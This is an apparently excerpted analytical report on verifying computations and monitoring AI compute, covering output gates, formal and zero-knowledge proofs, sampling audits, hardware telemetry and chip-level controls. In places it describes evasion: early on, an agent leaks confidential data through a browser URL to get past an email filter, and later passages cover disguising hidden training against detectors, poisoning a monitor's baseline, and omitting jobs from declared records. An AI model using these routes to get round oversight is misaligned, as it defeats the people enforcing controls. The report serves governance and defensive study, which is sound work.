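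In his example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its outgoing emails for confidential data. The agent gets confidential data from the database, writes it into a web address, and opens that address in the browser, which the filter doesn't cover. The design is meant to prevent this by making every request, including the browser's, pass through one gate.

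The argument about Rice's theorem is correct, but the same argument supports putting a guard around C programs. McCann acknowledges that operating systems and databases have long separated requests from actions. He says his new contributions are applying this separation to AI workflows and providing machine-checked proofs that no action in his model avoids the gate. Most agent software lets programs act directly, so developers add guards one tool at a time and leave gaps. If a monitor misses 1% of an agent's actions at random, it has a 63% chance of missing at least one in 100. Someone looking for the gap would find it sooner.

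Speed doesn't appear to be an obstacle. In McCann's measurements, a job took 0.23 milliseconds with the gate and 0.24 without it, a negligible difference. Passing along the information the gate needs added 0.38 milliseconds, which is small compared with the time an AI model takes to answer.

The gate can easily check whether an agent has permission to use the browser, but not whether a particular web address contains disguised confidential data. An agent that is allowed to open any address can therefore still send the data out through the gate. The regime could allow only a short list of addresses, which would be a sound check but, like other sound checks, would refuse some harmless requests. Otherwise the gate has to check content, and McCann himself argues that content filters fail because nobody can formally specify properties such as "harmful". He also says that the design enforces a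 bad policy as faithfully as a good one, and that existing systems would have to be rebuilt to use it.

A gate also does little when the computation itself is forbidden. A program that trains an AI model without authorisation might make no suspicious request until it saves the finished model. Any guard that inspects outputs fails if the program encrypts them first.

### How much longer approved programs can be

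Refusing a compliant program matters less if its author can rewrite it in a form the checker accepts. For "never print D", this is always possible. The author adds a guard of a few lines, the checker confirms that it is in place, and the program behaves as it did before.

Rules that require a program to stop are different. Suppose a checker approves only programs that always stop, and consider programs that turn one number into another. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that the shortest approved program for a task can be longer than an equivalent unapproved one by any factor you like.

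1. Write a program M that takes a number x, runs every approved program of up to 2^1000 characters on x, and outputs one more than the largest answer.
2. M always stops, because all the approved programs do. It is also short, since it consists of the checker, a few lines to run the programs, and the number 2^1000, which takes six characters to write.
3. For every x, M's answer is larger than the answer of any approved program of up to 2^1000 characters. So none of those programs computes the same function as M.
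4. A longer approved program can compute it, as long as the checker lets authors combine approved programs. The author pastes in all those programs one after another and compares their answers.

The shortest approved version of M therefore has more than 2^1000 characters, which no computer could store.

M is contrived, and the theorem guarantees only that such cases exist. The blog post *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) grants this but gives an ordinary program that is awkward to write in a restricted language. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, you can keep subtracting the smaller from the larger until one of them is 0. From 12 and 8 you get 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4, so the answer is 4. This takes four lines in a normal programming language. In Gödel's T, a language in which every program stops, the only loops count down by one. A programmer can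 still write the program, but must add a countdown that guarantees it finishes, which makes it longer and slower.

According to the post, this is because a program in such a language must contain the proof that it stops. If the author supplies the proof separately, as in proof-carrying code, the program itself can stay short and fast. The proof can still be very long, but the host only has to check it once.

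### The labour of proof

The standard example of how much work a full proof takes is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a formal proof that its 8,700 lines of C code behave as its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for every line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, or roughly half a working day per line of code. Nine of those 20 went into reusable tools and methods, and the team estimated that the proof for a similar kernel would take about six. During the work, they found 144 defects that earlier testing and use had missed.

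The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly-language code worked correctly.

AI models have begun to do some of this work. Because a mechanical checker verifies every step, a regime can accept a proof from an AI system without trusting the system itself. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for a program that met each one, with a proof that it did. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language that finds many proof steps automatically, 44% in Verus, and 27% in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the proof. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

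Most of those problems were short. In early 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reported a larger case: the AI model Claude had rewritten the widely used compression library zlib in Lean with little human help, and had proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. zlib is real software, but this one property is much easier to state than everything a kernel must do. Both results suggest that the work needed for a proof like seL4's, which took 20 person-years, is falling, but neither shows by how much. The saving would also be uneven. A customer with a small program could soon get a proof for very little, while one who submits millions of lines of old code would still face a large job, much of it working out what the code is supposed to do.

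### Nobody has a formal statement of "dangerous"

Every method in this section needs a precise rule. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so it doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out. Schneider describes the same problem for a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. A guard can enforce this rule only if someone has listed every way the program could send a message, and some of those ways may be hidden deep in the system. If the list is incomplete, messages can still get out through a route it omits, even when the guard works correctly.

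A rule against printing D is precise but too narrow. If D is the recipe for a toxin, a program proven never to print D could still print the recipe in French, with the steps in a different order, or with one ingredient replaced by another that works just as well. The regime could ban those versions too, but it can't list every way to describe a chemical process.

A regime could forbid anything that mentions certain chemicals. That rule is easy to check, but it would block textbooks, safety manuals and ordinary industrial software. The rule people actually want is that no program may give someone meaningful help in making a toxin. Whether a text does that depends on what the reader already knows, what equipment they have, and whether the instructions work in a real laboratory. Experts can often judge a particular case, though they sometimes disagree. Nobody has turned their judgment into a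 formula, so a program's author has no statement to prove.

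## Can someone prove that a hidden computation follows the rules?

Someone who knows the secret can prove that a hidden computation follows a rule, if the rule is precise. A certificate lets an inspector confirm that a readable program obeys a rule, and cryptographers can do the same for programs and data that the inspector never sees. Their main tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced it in 1985. A year later, Micali, Oded Goldreich and Avi Wigderson showed that every statement with quickly checkable evidence has such a proof, provided that one-way functions exist.

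### Proving that you hold a licence

Claus Schnorr published one of the simplest protocols in 1989. Suppose a regime gives each licensed customer a secret number x and publishes the remainder when 2^x is divided by 23. If x is 7, then 2^7 is 128 and the published number is 13. If 23 is replaced by a prime hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to recover x from the published number.

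The customer can convince an operator that it knows x as follows.

1. The customer picks a fresh random number k, say 4, and sends 2^4 = 16.
2. The operator picks a random challenge c between 0 and 10, say 3.
3. The customer computes k + cx = 4 + 21 = 25 and sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 3. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps when you divide by 23.)
4. The operator checks that 2^3 and 16 × 13^3 leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 8.

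Someone who doesn't know x can prepare for one challenge by guessing it and working backwards, but not for two, because anyone who could answer two could work out x. For example, the right answers to the challenges 3 and 5 are 3 and 6. Subtracting them shows that 2x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, so x is 7. A cheat passes one time in 11 here, and practical versions use so many possible challenges that guessing almost never works.

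The operator learns nothing about x, because it could have written the whole conversation alone by choosing the challenge and the answer first, then calculating the opening message that makes the check succeed. If the challenges are random, nobody can tell such a forgery from a record of a real conversation.

### Short proofs of long computations

To prove something about a long run, the prover (whoever makes the proof) needs a method whose proofs are much quicker to check than the run is to repeat. Most of these methods have three parts.

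The prover first commits to the program, the data and the intermediate values of the run. A commitment is a short string that fixes the data without revealing it. The prover can make one by hashing each piece, hashing the hashes in pairs, and repeating until one hash is left. The prover can later reveal a single piece along with a few of the hashes, and the inspector can confirm that the piece belongs to the committed data.

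The prover then expresses the run as equations. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output c gives a × b = c, and further equations connect each gate's output to the gates that use it.

Finally, the inspector checks the equations at a random point. Suppose the run has two steps, 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20. The prover finds polynomials that give the right values at step 1 and step 2:

- A(X) = 2X gives 2 and 4.
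- B(X) = 2X + 1 gives 3 and 5.
- C(X) = 14X − 8 gives 6 and 20.

Both steps are correct exactly when A × B − C is zero at X = 1 and X = 2, that is, when it is a multiple of (X − 1)(X − 2). Here it equals 4(X − 1)(X − 2). The inspector picks a point, say 10, and asks for the values of A, B and C there, which are 20, 21 and 132. The check passes because 20 × 21 − 132 = 288, which equals 4 × 9 × 8. If the prover had claimed that 4 × 5 = 21, C would have been 15X − 9, and A × B − C at 10 would have been 279. It would have equaled 4(X − 1)(X − 2) only at X = 1.

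A run with a million steps needs polynomials of higher degree, but the inspector still checks one point. A false claim passes the check at no more than about two million points. If the inspector picks the point at random from 2^128, the chance of accepting a false claim is below one in 10^32. In a zero-knowledge version, the prover also masks the polynomials with random numbers so that the inspector learns nothing about the run from the values at the chosen point.

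Neural networks consist mostly of sums of products, and most provers for them use a related method called sumcheck (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). Sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^30 terms, about a billion, to 30 short rounds with one random challenge each. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover commits to a table of all valid input-output pairs and shows that every pair in the run appears in it.

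### What the proofs guarantee

An honest prover can always convince the inspector, while a dishonest one has only a tiny chance of doing so. In some interactive proofs, that chance stays tiny even if the dishonest prover has unlimited computing power. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) build proofs of this kind and need only one-way functions to make them zero-knowledge.

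Most practical systems give up some of that certainty to produce a file that anyone can check later. The prover computes each challenge by hashing everything sent so far, which is called the Fiat–Shamir transformation. The security argument treats the hash as a perfectly random function, which no real hash is, according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) reports that, for an important family of proof systems and any choice of hash function, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov built a circuit for which the system accepts a false statement. Their circuits are contrived, but a customer who writes the program could choose such a circuit.

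Software mistakes are a more ordinary risk. If a programmer hashes only part of the conversation, a cheat may be able to turn a valid proof into a false one, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of weaknesses in these systems. Xia and his co-authors found another mistake while testing a reworked public release of zkLLM, a prover for language models. The code did not tie the model's weights to the claim, so proofs still passed after someone altered the weights.

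### Why this does not contradict Rice's theorem

A proof about one run doesn't need the general decision procedure that Rice's theorem rules out, because the program, the input and the number of steps are fixed, and anyone who had them could settle the question by repeating the run. With the proof, an inspector can check the run without repeating it or seeing the data. But the proof covers only that run. The owner of G, which prints D for the right password, can prove that G printed 0 for a wrong one without revealing that G can print D.

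To prove something about every input, the prover must already have a certificate. A zero-knowledge proof hides the certificate but doesn't help the prover find it, so whoever wrote C would still have to prove Goldbach's conjecture first.

When a customer runs a program under FHE, the key-holder can prove both that it knows the key for this encryption and that the result decrypts to something other than D. Decrypting and comparing is a small computation, so this proof could take fairly little compute, but an evader could still pass by scrambling D first. The regime could instead ask for a proof that the encrypted program is on a list of approved ones. If the list has a million entries, the customer can prove this with a chain of about 20 hashes, without revealing which entry it used. Customers would have to get new programs approved first.

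For an obfuscated program, its author proves a different statement, which is that they know three things: a readable program, a certificate that it never prints D, and the random choices that scramble it into exactly this file. The scrambled file computes the same function as the readable program, so it never prints D either. Honest authors can again show that they are honest by adding a guard that blocks D, certifying the guarded program, and then scrambling it. No one can give this proof for an obfuscated G, because no certificate for G exists.

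This proof is not yet practical for iO. Scrambling the 4-bit circuit took six hours, so if proving were 1,000 times slower, the proof would take over 250 days.

### What it costs to prove a model's answer

A company that hosts a language model might have to show that a particular approved model wrote an answer. In 2024 zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU) to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. *DiFR* (2025) notes that, at that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days if each token needed its own proof. Newer systems avoid much of this work by proving the whole answer at once.

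Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports proving a 32-billion-parameter model's computation of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. This took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Solberg therefore intends them for models with public weights, or for auditors.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a concurrent system from the AI company Anthropic that does hide the weights. It handles a model with 400 billion parameters, of which the model uses about 16 billion for each token. FlashProve takes about as long per active parameter and token as *Sable* does on its 32-billion-parameter models. By default, though, each proof covers only one token of output, the most likely one after 1,024 tokens.

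| Model and task | Reported by | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Slowdown against plain computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, one pass with zkLLM | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | 249 to 341 times, measured on single layers by Xia and colleagues |
| 270 million parameters, 1,024 tokens, with DeepProve | Xia and colleagues | 1,278 s | 18 MB | 5.1 s | Not measured |
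| 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens, with *Sable* | Solberg | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s | 41 to 50 times |
| 400 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens, with FlashProve | Solberg | About 9 s each, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Not given | Not given |
| 7 billion parameters, one fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens, with VeriLoRA | Xia and colleagues | 253 s | Not given | 40 s | 11,100 times |

The teams used different chips and proved different things, so their times don't show which system is fastest. Proving is slow partly because many systems compute with 256-bit numbers, while AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit ones. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, these values take up about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, so the prover handles one layer at a time. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof of about 7 kB for each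 layer and links the layers with hashes so that many machines can work at once.

Rounding causes a different problem. AI chips round their results, and the rounding can change with the order in which a chip adds numbers, so the same prompt can give slightly different answers. Solberg replaces the model with a whole-number version and proves that version's computation exactly. In one test, its most likely next word matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The proof covers what customers receive only if the host serves them the whole-number version. Das and colleagues have a protocol for proving that an answer is close to the exact one, with both sides rounding, but so far it is theoretical.

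A valid proof also doesn't show that a large model did the work. Xia and colleagues point out that someone can choose the weights of a large network so that it behaves like a much smaller one, and the proof will still pass. A rule about a model's capability would therefore need more than a proof that a network of a certain size ran.

### What it costs to prove training

Training is harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, involves random choices, and builds each step on the last, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). The fine-tuning step in the table changed only a small add-on to the model, yet proving it took 11,100 times as long as running it. At that ratio, proving a full ten-day training run would take about 300 years on the same chips. Training is much easier to prove for small networks. A system called zkDL proved each update of a 10-million-parameter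 network in under a second, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). The same paper warns that a proof of training doesn't hide the training method, which companies often treat as a trade secret.

An auditor may not need a proof of every step. In a system called ZkAudit, the developer commits to the training data and the weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can later choose any function of the data and weights, such as whether the data contain D, and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. Proving the training still takes the most computation.

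*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor picks. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, the proof takes about 131 seconds, however long the training lasted. That time is the sum of separate benchmarks of the individual operations. The proof reveals nothing about which data the developer used.

### Proofs about encrypted computations

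Under FHE, an operator can tamper with an answer without decrypting it, for example by adding 1 to flip an encrypted bit. Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (2026) add in *Batch, Pack, and Prove* that in some settings a dishonest operator can use such tampering to recover the key.

Verifiable FHE adds a proof that the operator ran the agreed circuit on the encrypted data. An inspector could also use it to confirm that the operator ran a required filter that blanks out D.

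These proofs take a lot of computation because the encrypted computation is much larger than the original, and because FHE and most proof systems use different kinds of arithmetic. Cascudo and colleagues tested tiny neural networks with 30 inputs and two hidden layers. For the largest network, one part of the proof took almost six minutes on a single processor thread. They estimated the time for most of the other parts from smaller benchmarks and left evaluating the computation needed for checking to future work.

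Their networks are small enough to need no refreshes (bootstrapping). In *Northstar*, Yeoh, Eloul and colleagues (2026) report that a general-purpose method took nearly half an hour to prove one refresh. They claim that their own method is the first to keep proving time, checking time and proof size low together. At half an hour each, the 5,890 refreshes for the encrypted Llama-3-8B prompt would take about four months to prove. Those refreshes also use a different scheme, and each handles far more data.

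*Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) replaces the proof with a report, signed by a protected chip, that the right software did the encrypted computation. The chip never needs the decryption key, so someone who breaks its protection can fake the report but still can't read the data.

### Recomputing a random sample

Repeating some of the work often takes less computing than producing a proof. The operator records its jobs and sends the inspector a hash of each record. The inspector then picks jobs at random, and the two sides recompute them on equipment that both trust. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests a version for rivals who share no trusted equipment, in which each side recomputes the jobs on its own machine inside the sealed facility and they compare results before releasing a verdict. The records never leave the building. The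 operator must also log details such as the chip type, the software version and the number of requests in each batch, because these affect rounding, and recomputing under different conditions will make honest work look dishonest.

If a fraction p of the recorded jobs is false and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of jobs are false, 300 random checks will find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If 0.1% are false, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of jobs. For an operator that runs a million similar jobs a day, 3,000 checks add 0.3% to the computing bill.

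Sampling also makes slow zero-knowledge proofs practical. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs serving a 13-billion-parameter model. If 100 of them ran zkLLM all day, they would produce about 11,000 proofs. With no failures, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes an even lighter method. The operator commits to every value in a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along one path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. The proof is about 3.4 MB and reveals some of the model's weights, and checking only one path may miss a small deviation.

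Sampling works best against violations that happen often. If one job in a million prints D, 3,000 checks have a 0.3% chance of including it. Covertly training a large model would probably require falsifying many records, but getting one forbidden recipe requires falsifying only one.

### Missing provers and missing jobs

All of these methods need a formal rule, as certificates do, and the prover's cooperation. An operator can turn away a customer who won't supply a proof, but if the run has finished, the inspector can't produce the proof without the customer's secrets.

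An operator can also leave jobs off the list. Suppose it runs 1,000 jobs and declares 990. Every proof and recomputation of those 990 can succeed while the other ten train a forbidden model. Checking more samples doesn't help, because the inspector draws them from the declared jobs. To find the missing ten, the inspector needs evidence from outside the list, such as a count of the chips and a record of what they did the whole time.

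## What do these limits imply for proposals to monitor computing?

These limits imply that a monitor can measure how much computing a customer uses and can often tell what broad kind of job it is, but can learn what the job is for only with the customer's help. Existing proposals differ mainly in how much help they require. A cloud company needs no help to measure its customers' usage, while a verification system between rival states needs the operator to record everything its chips do and disclose any part of that record on request.

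### Cloud companies that classify their customers' jobs

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies protect AI models from theft and check on their customers. The checks would rely on records of how many chips a customer rents, hours of use, power consumption and traffic between machines.

These data give an upper limit on the number of operations in any job. A customer who rents 1,000 chips for a day, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, can perform at most about 8.6 × 10^22 operations, whatever the program. That is less than a thousandth of 10^26, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching that level in 90 days took about 60,000 of the best chips in 2024, so very few customers could do it. Rice's theorem does not apply to this count, because the count is a property of the run, not of the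 function the program computes.

A customer can stay under a reporting threshold by splitting a run between several cloud companies. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that companies also watch how fast a customer uses computing, since even part of a huge job needs many chips at once.

It is harder to tell what kind of job is running. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably sort jobs into AI training, inference and everything else. Some of the best evidence at the time came from classifiers trained on records of over 3,000 jobs on a cluster at MIT, which told AI jobs apart across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to a commercial cloud. Researchers had mostly run the jobs, on only a few types of machine and probably with more uniform software than real customers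 use. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if an error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Researchers have since tested monitors against operators who disguise training as something else. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses counters built into the chip, such as power, temperature and memory use, which a cloud company can read with almost no overhead. Gargiulo and Kulp clamp a probe to the chip's power cable, a method that works even if the operator falsifies the counters. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses the same kind of probe to check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Kimpson and colleagues simulate a meter for a whole data centre.

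| Test | What the monitor measures | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Nine of the chip's own counters, once a second | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% of other work flagged as training | Caught 43–87% of the time |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one chip's power cable | 97% accuracy | Caught 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an added rule |
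| Kimpson | Current in one chip's power cable | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | Caught in at least 99.9% of five-second windows |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data centre | At least 96% caught, at 1% false alarms | Caught in as few as 27% of five-minute observations, but in 87% of runs over a day |

In the telemetry test, the disguises hardest to detect came from attackers who had a copy of the detector. One attacker trained only while the copy put the chance that the job was training below 30%, and switched to other work whenever the estimate rose. This puts the trick of Fred Cohen's virus into practice. Such attacks evaded one version of the detector up to 94% of the time, until the defenders retrained it. Training spread across several chips was much harder to hide. The detector caught at least 99.6% of those attempts, which matters because training large models requires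 many chips.

Disguises also slow training down. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. In small experiments, the disguise that worked best against the data-centre meter needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. A hidden run would therefore use roughly 1.4 to 3.7 times as much computing as an open one, which may deter a company but probably not a government. FHE would slow training far more, by roughly 3,000-fold, so an operator who wants to hide training has little reason to encrypt it.

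Most detectors are trained to recognize forbidden work and may miss forms that were not in their training examples. Kimpson trained his only on the declared work, and it flags anything else, much as a sound checker rejects any program it cannot verify. It detected all 188 episodes of training that he hid inside declared inference, typically within three seconds. But he used one chip and a small model, and he did not test an operator who adapts the disguise to the monitor.

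The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson used recordings of an idle chip to set the alarm threshold, but left them out of the data that defined normal work, the monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. An operator could cause a similar failure on purpose by training during the recording. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training. The monitor still flagged undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with a known training job would have found nothing wrong. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would also produce about 27,000 a day.

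An inspector can combine several monitors. If two monitors each miss 13% of hidden runs, and their misses are independent, fewer than 2% of those runs escape both. But an evader would look for a disguise that defeats both, so the misses would not be independent. McCann argues more generally that each added layer of monitoring costs more and catches less.

None of these monitors reveals what a model is learning or what a customer asks it. A perfect detector would give the same result for a model that designs medicines and one that designs toxins. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may also stop being a reliable basis for regulation as developers get more out of models by spending extra computing on each answer, and as fine-tuning improves.

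### A verification system for rival states

Cankaya's design tries to check the content of the computing. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It assumes that the operator is a government working with all its domestic companies, and that the inspector is a rival government that may try to steal the operator's secrets. Devices on the network cables send the inspector hashes of the traffic. Computers in a sealed room repeat a random sample of the jobs, and the room releases only an answer whose form both sides have agreed.

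Cankaya wants this much detail because a count of operations, or the split between training and inference, would show little about whether people were following the rules that governments might agree on. Those rules might, for example, allow only approved models to run, or forbid uses such as fraud, covert influence campaigns or help with weapons.

The rule about approved models is much easier to enforce than a rule against forbidden uses, because recomputation can determine whether an approved model produced each answer in the sample. Deciding whether an answer helped someone build a weapon requires judgment, and somebody has to write a program to make that judgment inside the sealed room. The program will sometimes miss violations or flag innocent requests. Cankaya considers forbidden use of an approved model the hardest violation to detect.

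Encrypting a job would not let it pass inspection. If the inspector recomputed a job run under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the result would be the same unreadable numbers, but the inspector could report the job as a violation because it does not run an approved model on readable text.

Cankaya answers the objection that a random sample misses rare violations by arguing that a government cheating on an agreement must escape detection every time, since the inspector needs to catch it only once. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. This argument is strong against covert training but weak against a weapons programme that needs to obtain a recipe only once.

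False alarms could also be dangerous between states. A mismatched hash could result from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray flipping a bit. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning, and wants both sides to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. The operator would have to accept guards, cameras and inspectors in its data centres. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept the system only if it cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

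### Rules built into the chips

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose building inspection into the hardware, in a design they call flexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"). A tamper-proof enclosure holds an AI chip and a small secure processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through the processor, which can block it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the chip wipes its secrets and disables itself.

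The secure processor checks a program as it runs, so it can enforce rules that are broken at a definite moment in the run. It could limit the total number of operations in a training run, the size of the training data or the number of chips that work together, and it could require a valid licence. It could enforce a ban on certain training data just as easily if the regime lists the exact files. A ban on "dangerous biology" would be much harder to enforce, because nobody has a formal definition of it.

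A customer could still run an obfuscated or encrypted program on such a chip, and the processor could not identify its purpose. But encrypted jobs would reach a limit on operations much sooner. If FHE increases the number of operations by the same factor as the running time, a customer with a limit of 10^26 could do only about 3 × 10^22 operations of useful work under encryption.

The design covers only chips that have the enclosure, so it needs chip makers to cooperate. It also needs owners to trust it, so Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design and would not let a chip send out any information that its owner had not reviewed. A group of authorised parties would have to sign every change to the rules. Chips might stop working unless their owners installed updates, say every three months, and those updates could impose ever stricter rules. To prevent this, owners could be allowed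 to return at any time to a permanent minimal rule that limits only how many chips work together.

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version could work, but unsure how secure it would be or how much it would slow the chips. They expected development to take several years.

### Monitoring inside protected hardware

Trusted execution hardware hides a job's data from the operator but produces a signed report identifying the program that is running. Gloria Z proposes using this for oversight. A company offering an AI model would build the safety filter, access checks and an activity log into the program. Auditors could then use the report to confirm that the company is running this program, unaltered, without seeing any user's conversation.

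The auditors don't have to judge arbitrary programs, because they can study one program at length and refuse the rest. The company has to open its code to them in a form that lets them build an identical copy and compare hashes. Several companies already do much of this to convince customers that nobody can read their data.

A report may not cover everything that affects what the program does. In its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, the security firm Trail of Bits found that settings outside the hash could change the program's behaviour. The report also covers only one job, so an operator could run a second job on the same machine. If a data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, secretly diverted 1% of them, those chips would perform 10^24 operations in under four months, which is the strict limit on training in a treaty that MIRI has drafted.

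An auditor could look for such jobs by asking at random times for a quick calculation that uses the approved model's weights. A chip that had swapped out those weights for another model's could not return the result in time. However, Gloria Z doubts that today's hardware is enough against a government, which can tamper with its own machines and may have influence over the chip maker.

### Four kinds of program and four instruments

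How a regime can enforce a rule about content, such as the rule against printing D, depends on whether the inspector can read the program and whether the author wants to help. In the last row of the table, the customer has encrypted both the program and its data with FHE and holds the key.

| Program | Reading the code | Testing | Guarding outputs | Demanding proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, cooperative author | Works | Finds accidents | Works | Works, with some labour |
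| Readable, hostile author | Works only by refusing doubtful programs | Misses hidden triggers | Blocks plain D | Works for the rule as written |
| Obfuscated | Fails | Misses hidden triggers | Blocks plain D | Possible, but not yet practical |
| Encrypted | Fails | Fails | Blocks plain D, unseen | Works if the key-holder helps |

A cooperative author will write code in a style that a sound checker can approve. Testing will find many accidental violations, because nobody has hidden them behind a password. A guard on the outputs stops any that remain, since the author isn't trying to disguise D. The author can also supply a proof, though writing one may take a lot of work.

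If a hostile author submits G, an inspector who reads the code can be sure of stopping it only by refusing every program that a checker cannot approve. Testing won't find the password. A guard blocks D in plain form but not when the program scrambles it first, though the inspector may notice the scrambling in the code. Requiring a proof keeps G out, but a program that prints only a scrambled D can satisfy the rule as written.

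Obfuscated code is almost useless to the inspector, and tests catch only frequent violations. A guard blocks unscrambled D as before, but the inspector can no longer see whether the program scrambles D. With the strongest form of obfuscation, proving that the file is an obfuscated version of a certified program would still take far too long.

If the program is fully encrypted, the operator can read neither its code nor the results of a test. A filter can still blank out an undisguised copy of program D without the operator seeing it, and a key-holder who cooperates can prove that the program is on an approved list.

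### What a regime could demand

A regime can limit the quantity of computing instead of inspecting its content. The records that Heim and colleagues describe and the chips that Petrie and colleagues propose both suit this approach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers slowing the connections between chips to a speed that could be enough for inference but too low for large training runs. It finds the idea promising but lists many drawbacks. Quantity limits work even when jobs are encrypted or obfuscated. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* calls such controls "a blunt instrument" because rules about powerful chips also affect many people who aren't building advanced AI. Quantity limits also miss jobs small enough to run on a laptop, such as a program that prints a recipe.

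A regime can also make disclosure or proof a condition of using a data centre. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable for cloud companies to read their customers' code and data. They hope that protected hardware will let customers prove particular facts, such as a model's result on a safety test, without revealing anything else. Large companies would find this condition easier to meet than small ones, since proofs and audits take skilled work, so a regime would have to decide how to treat honest customers who can't afford them.

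Inspectors can also monitor people, buildings and materials instead of programs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists cameras in data centres, satellite and infrared images, information from equipment suppliers, news reports and social media. It also suggests checking the design of data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear sites, so that nobody can build one with a hidden room full of chips. Kimpson and colleagues mention whistleblowers and interviews with staff, although both require some trust in the operator's employees.

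No theorem about programs limits monitoring of the resources a project needs. This approach suits large computing projects, which need buildings, electricity and staff, though AI training spread over many small sites is harder to find. It also suits weapons such as toxins, because making one from a recipe requires ingredients and equipment, and inspectors can monitor those purchases whatever computer produced the recipe. It does little against attack code, which can do damage without anyone buying anything.

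### Should a regime restrict encrypted workloads?

The table suggests a ban on encrypted computing, though none of the four proposals includes one. If customers may not hide their programs, the inspector never has to deal with the cases in the last two rows. A ban on FHE would be fairly easy to enforce inside a data centre, because operators can usually recognise the very large keys it needs. At today's prices the ban would inconvenience few people, and customers who wanted secrecy from the cloud company could still use protected hardware that runs approved software. A supporter could argue that honest customers rarely need a computation that nobody else can examine, and that a hostile customer could do great harm with one.

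One reason for encryption is that hospitals, banks and law firms keep other people's secrets on rented machines. Lu (2025) reports in *Compute Monitoring* that the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all promise such customers encryption and protected hardware. Amazon and Microsoft also let customers hold their own keys, so that the company cannot read the data.

Encryption also reduces some of the dangers that monitoring is meant to address. Regulators can do little about an AI model once someone has stolen it, and Heim and colleagues think that cloud companies' usual security would almost certainly fail against state hackers. A master key for inspectors would be a target for the same hackers. Inspectors might also steal the operator's data, so Cankaya's design never lets it leave the building.

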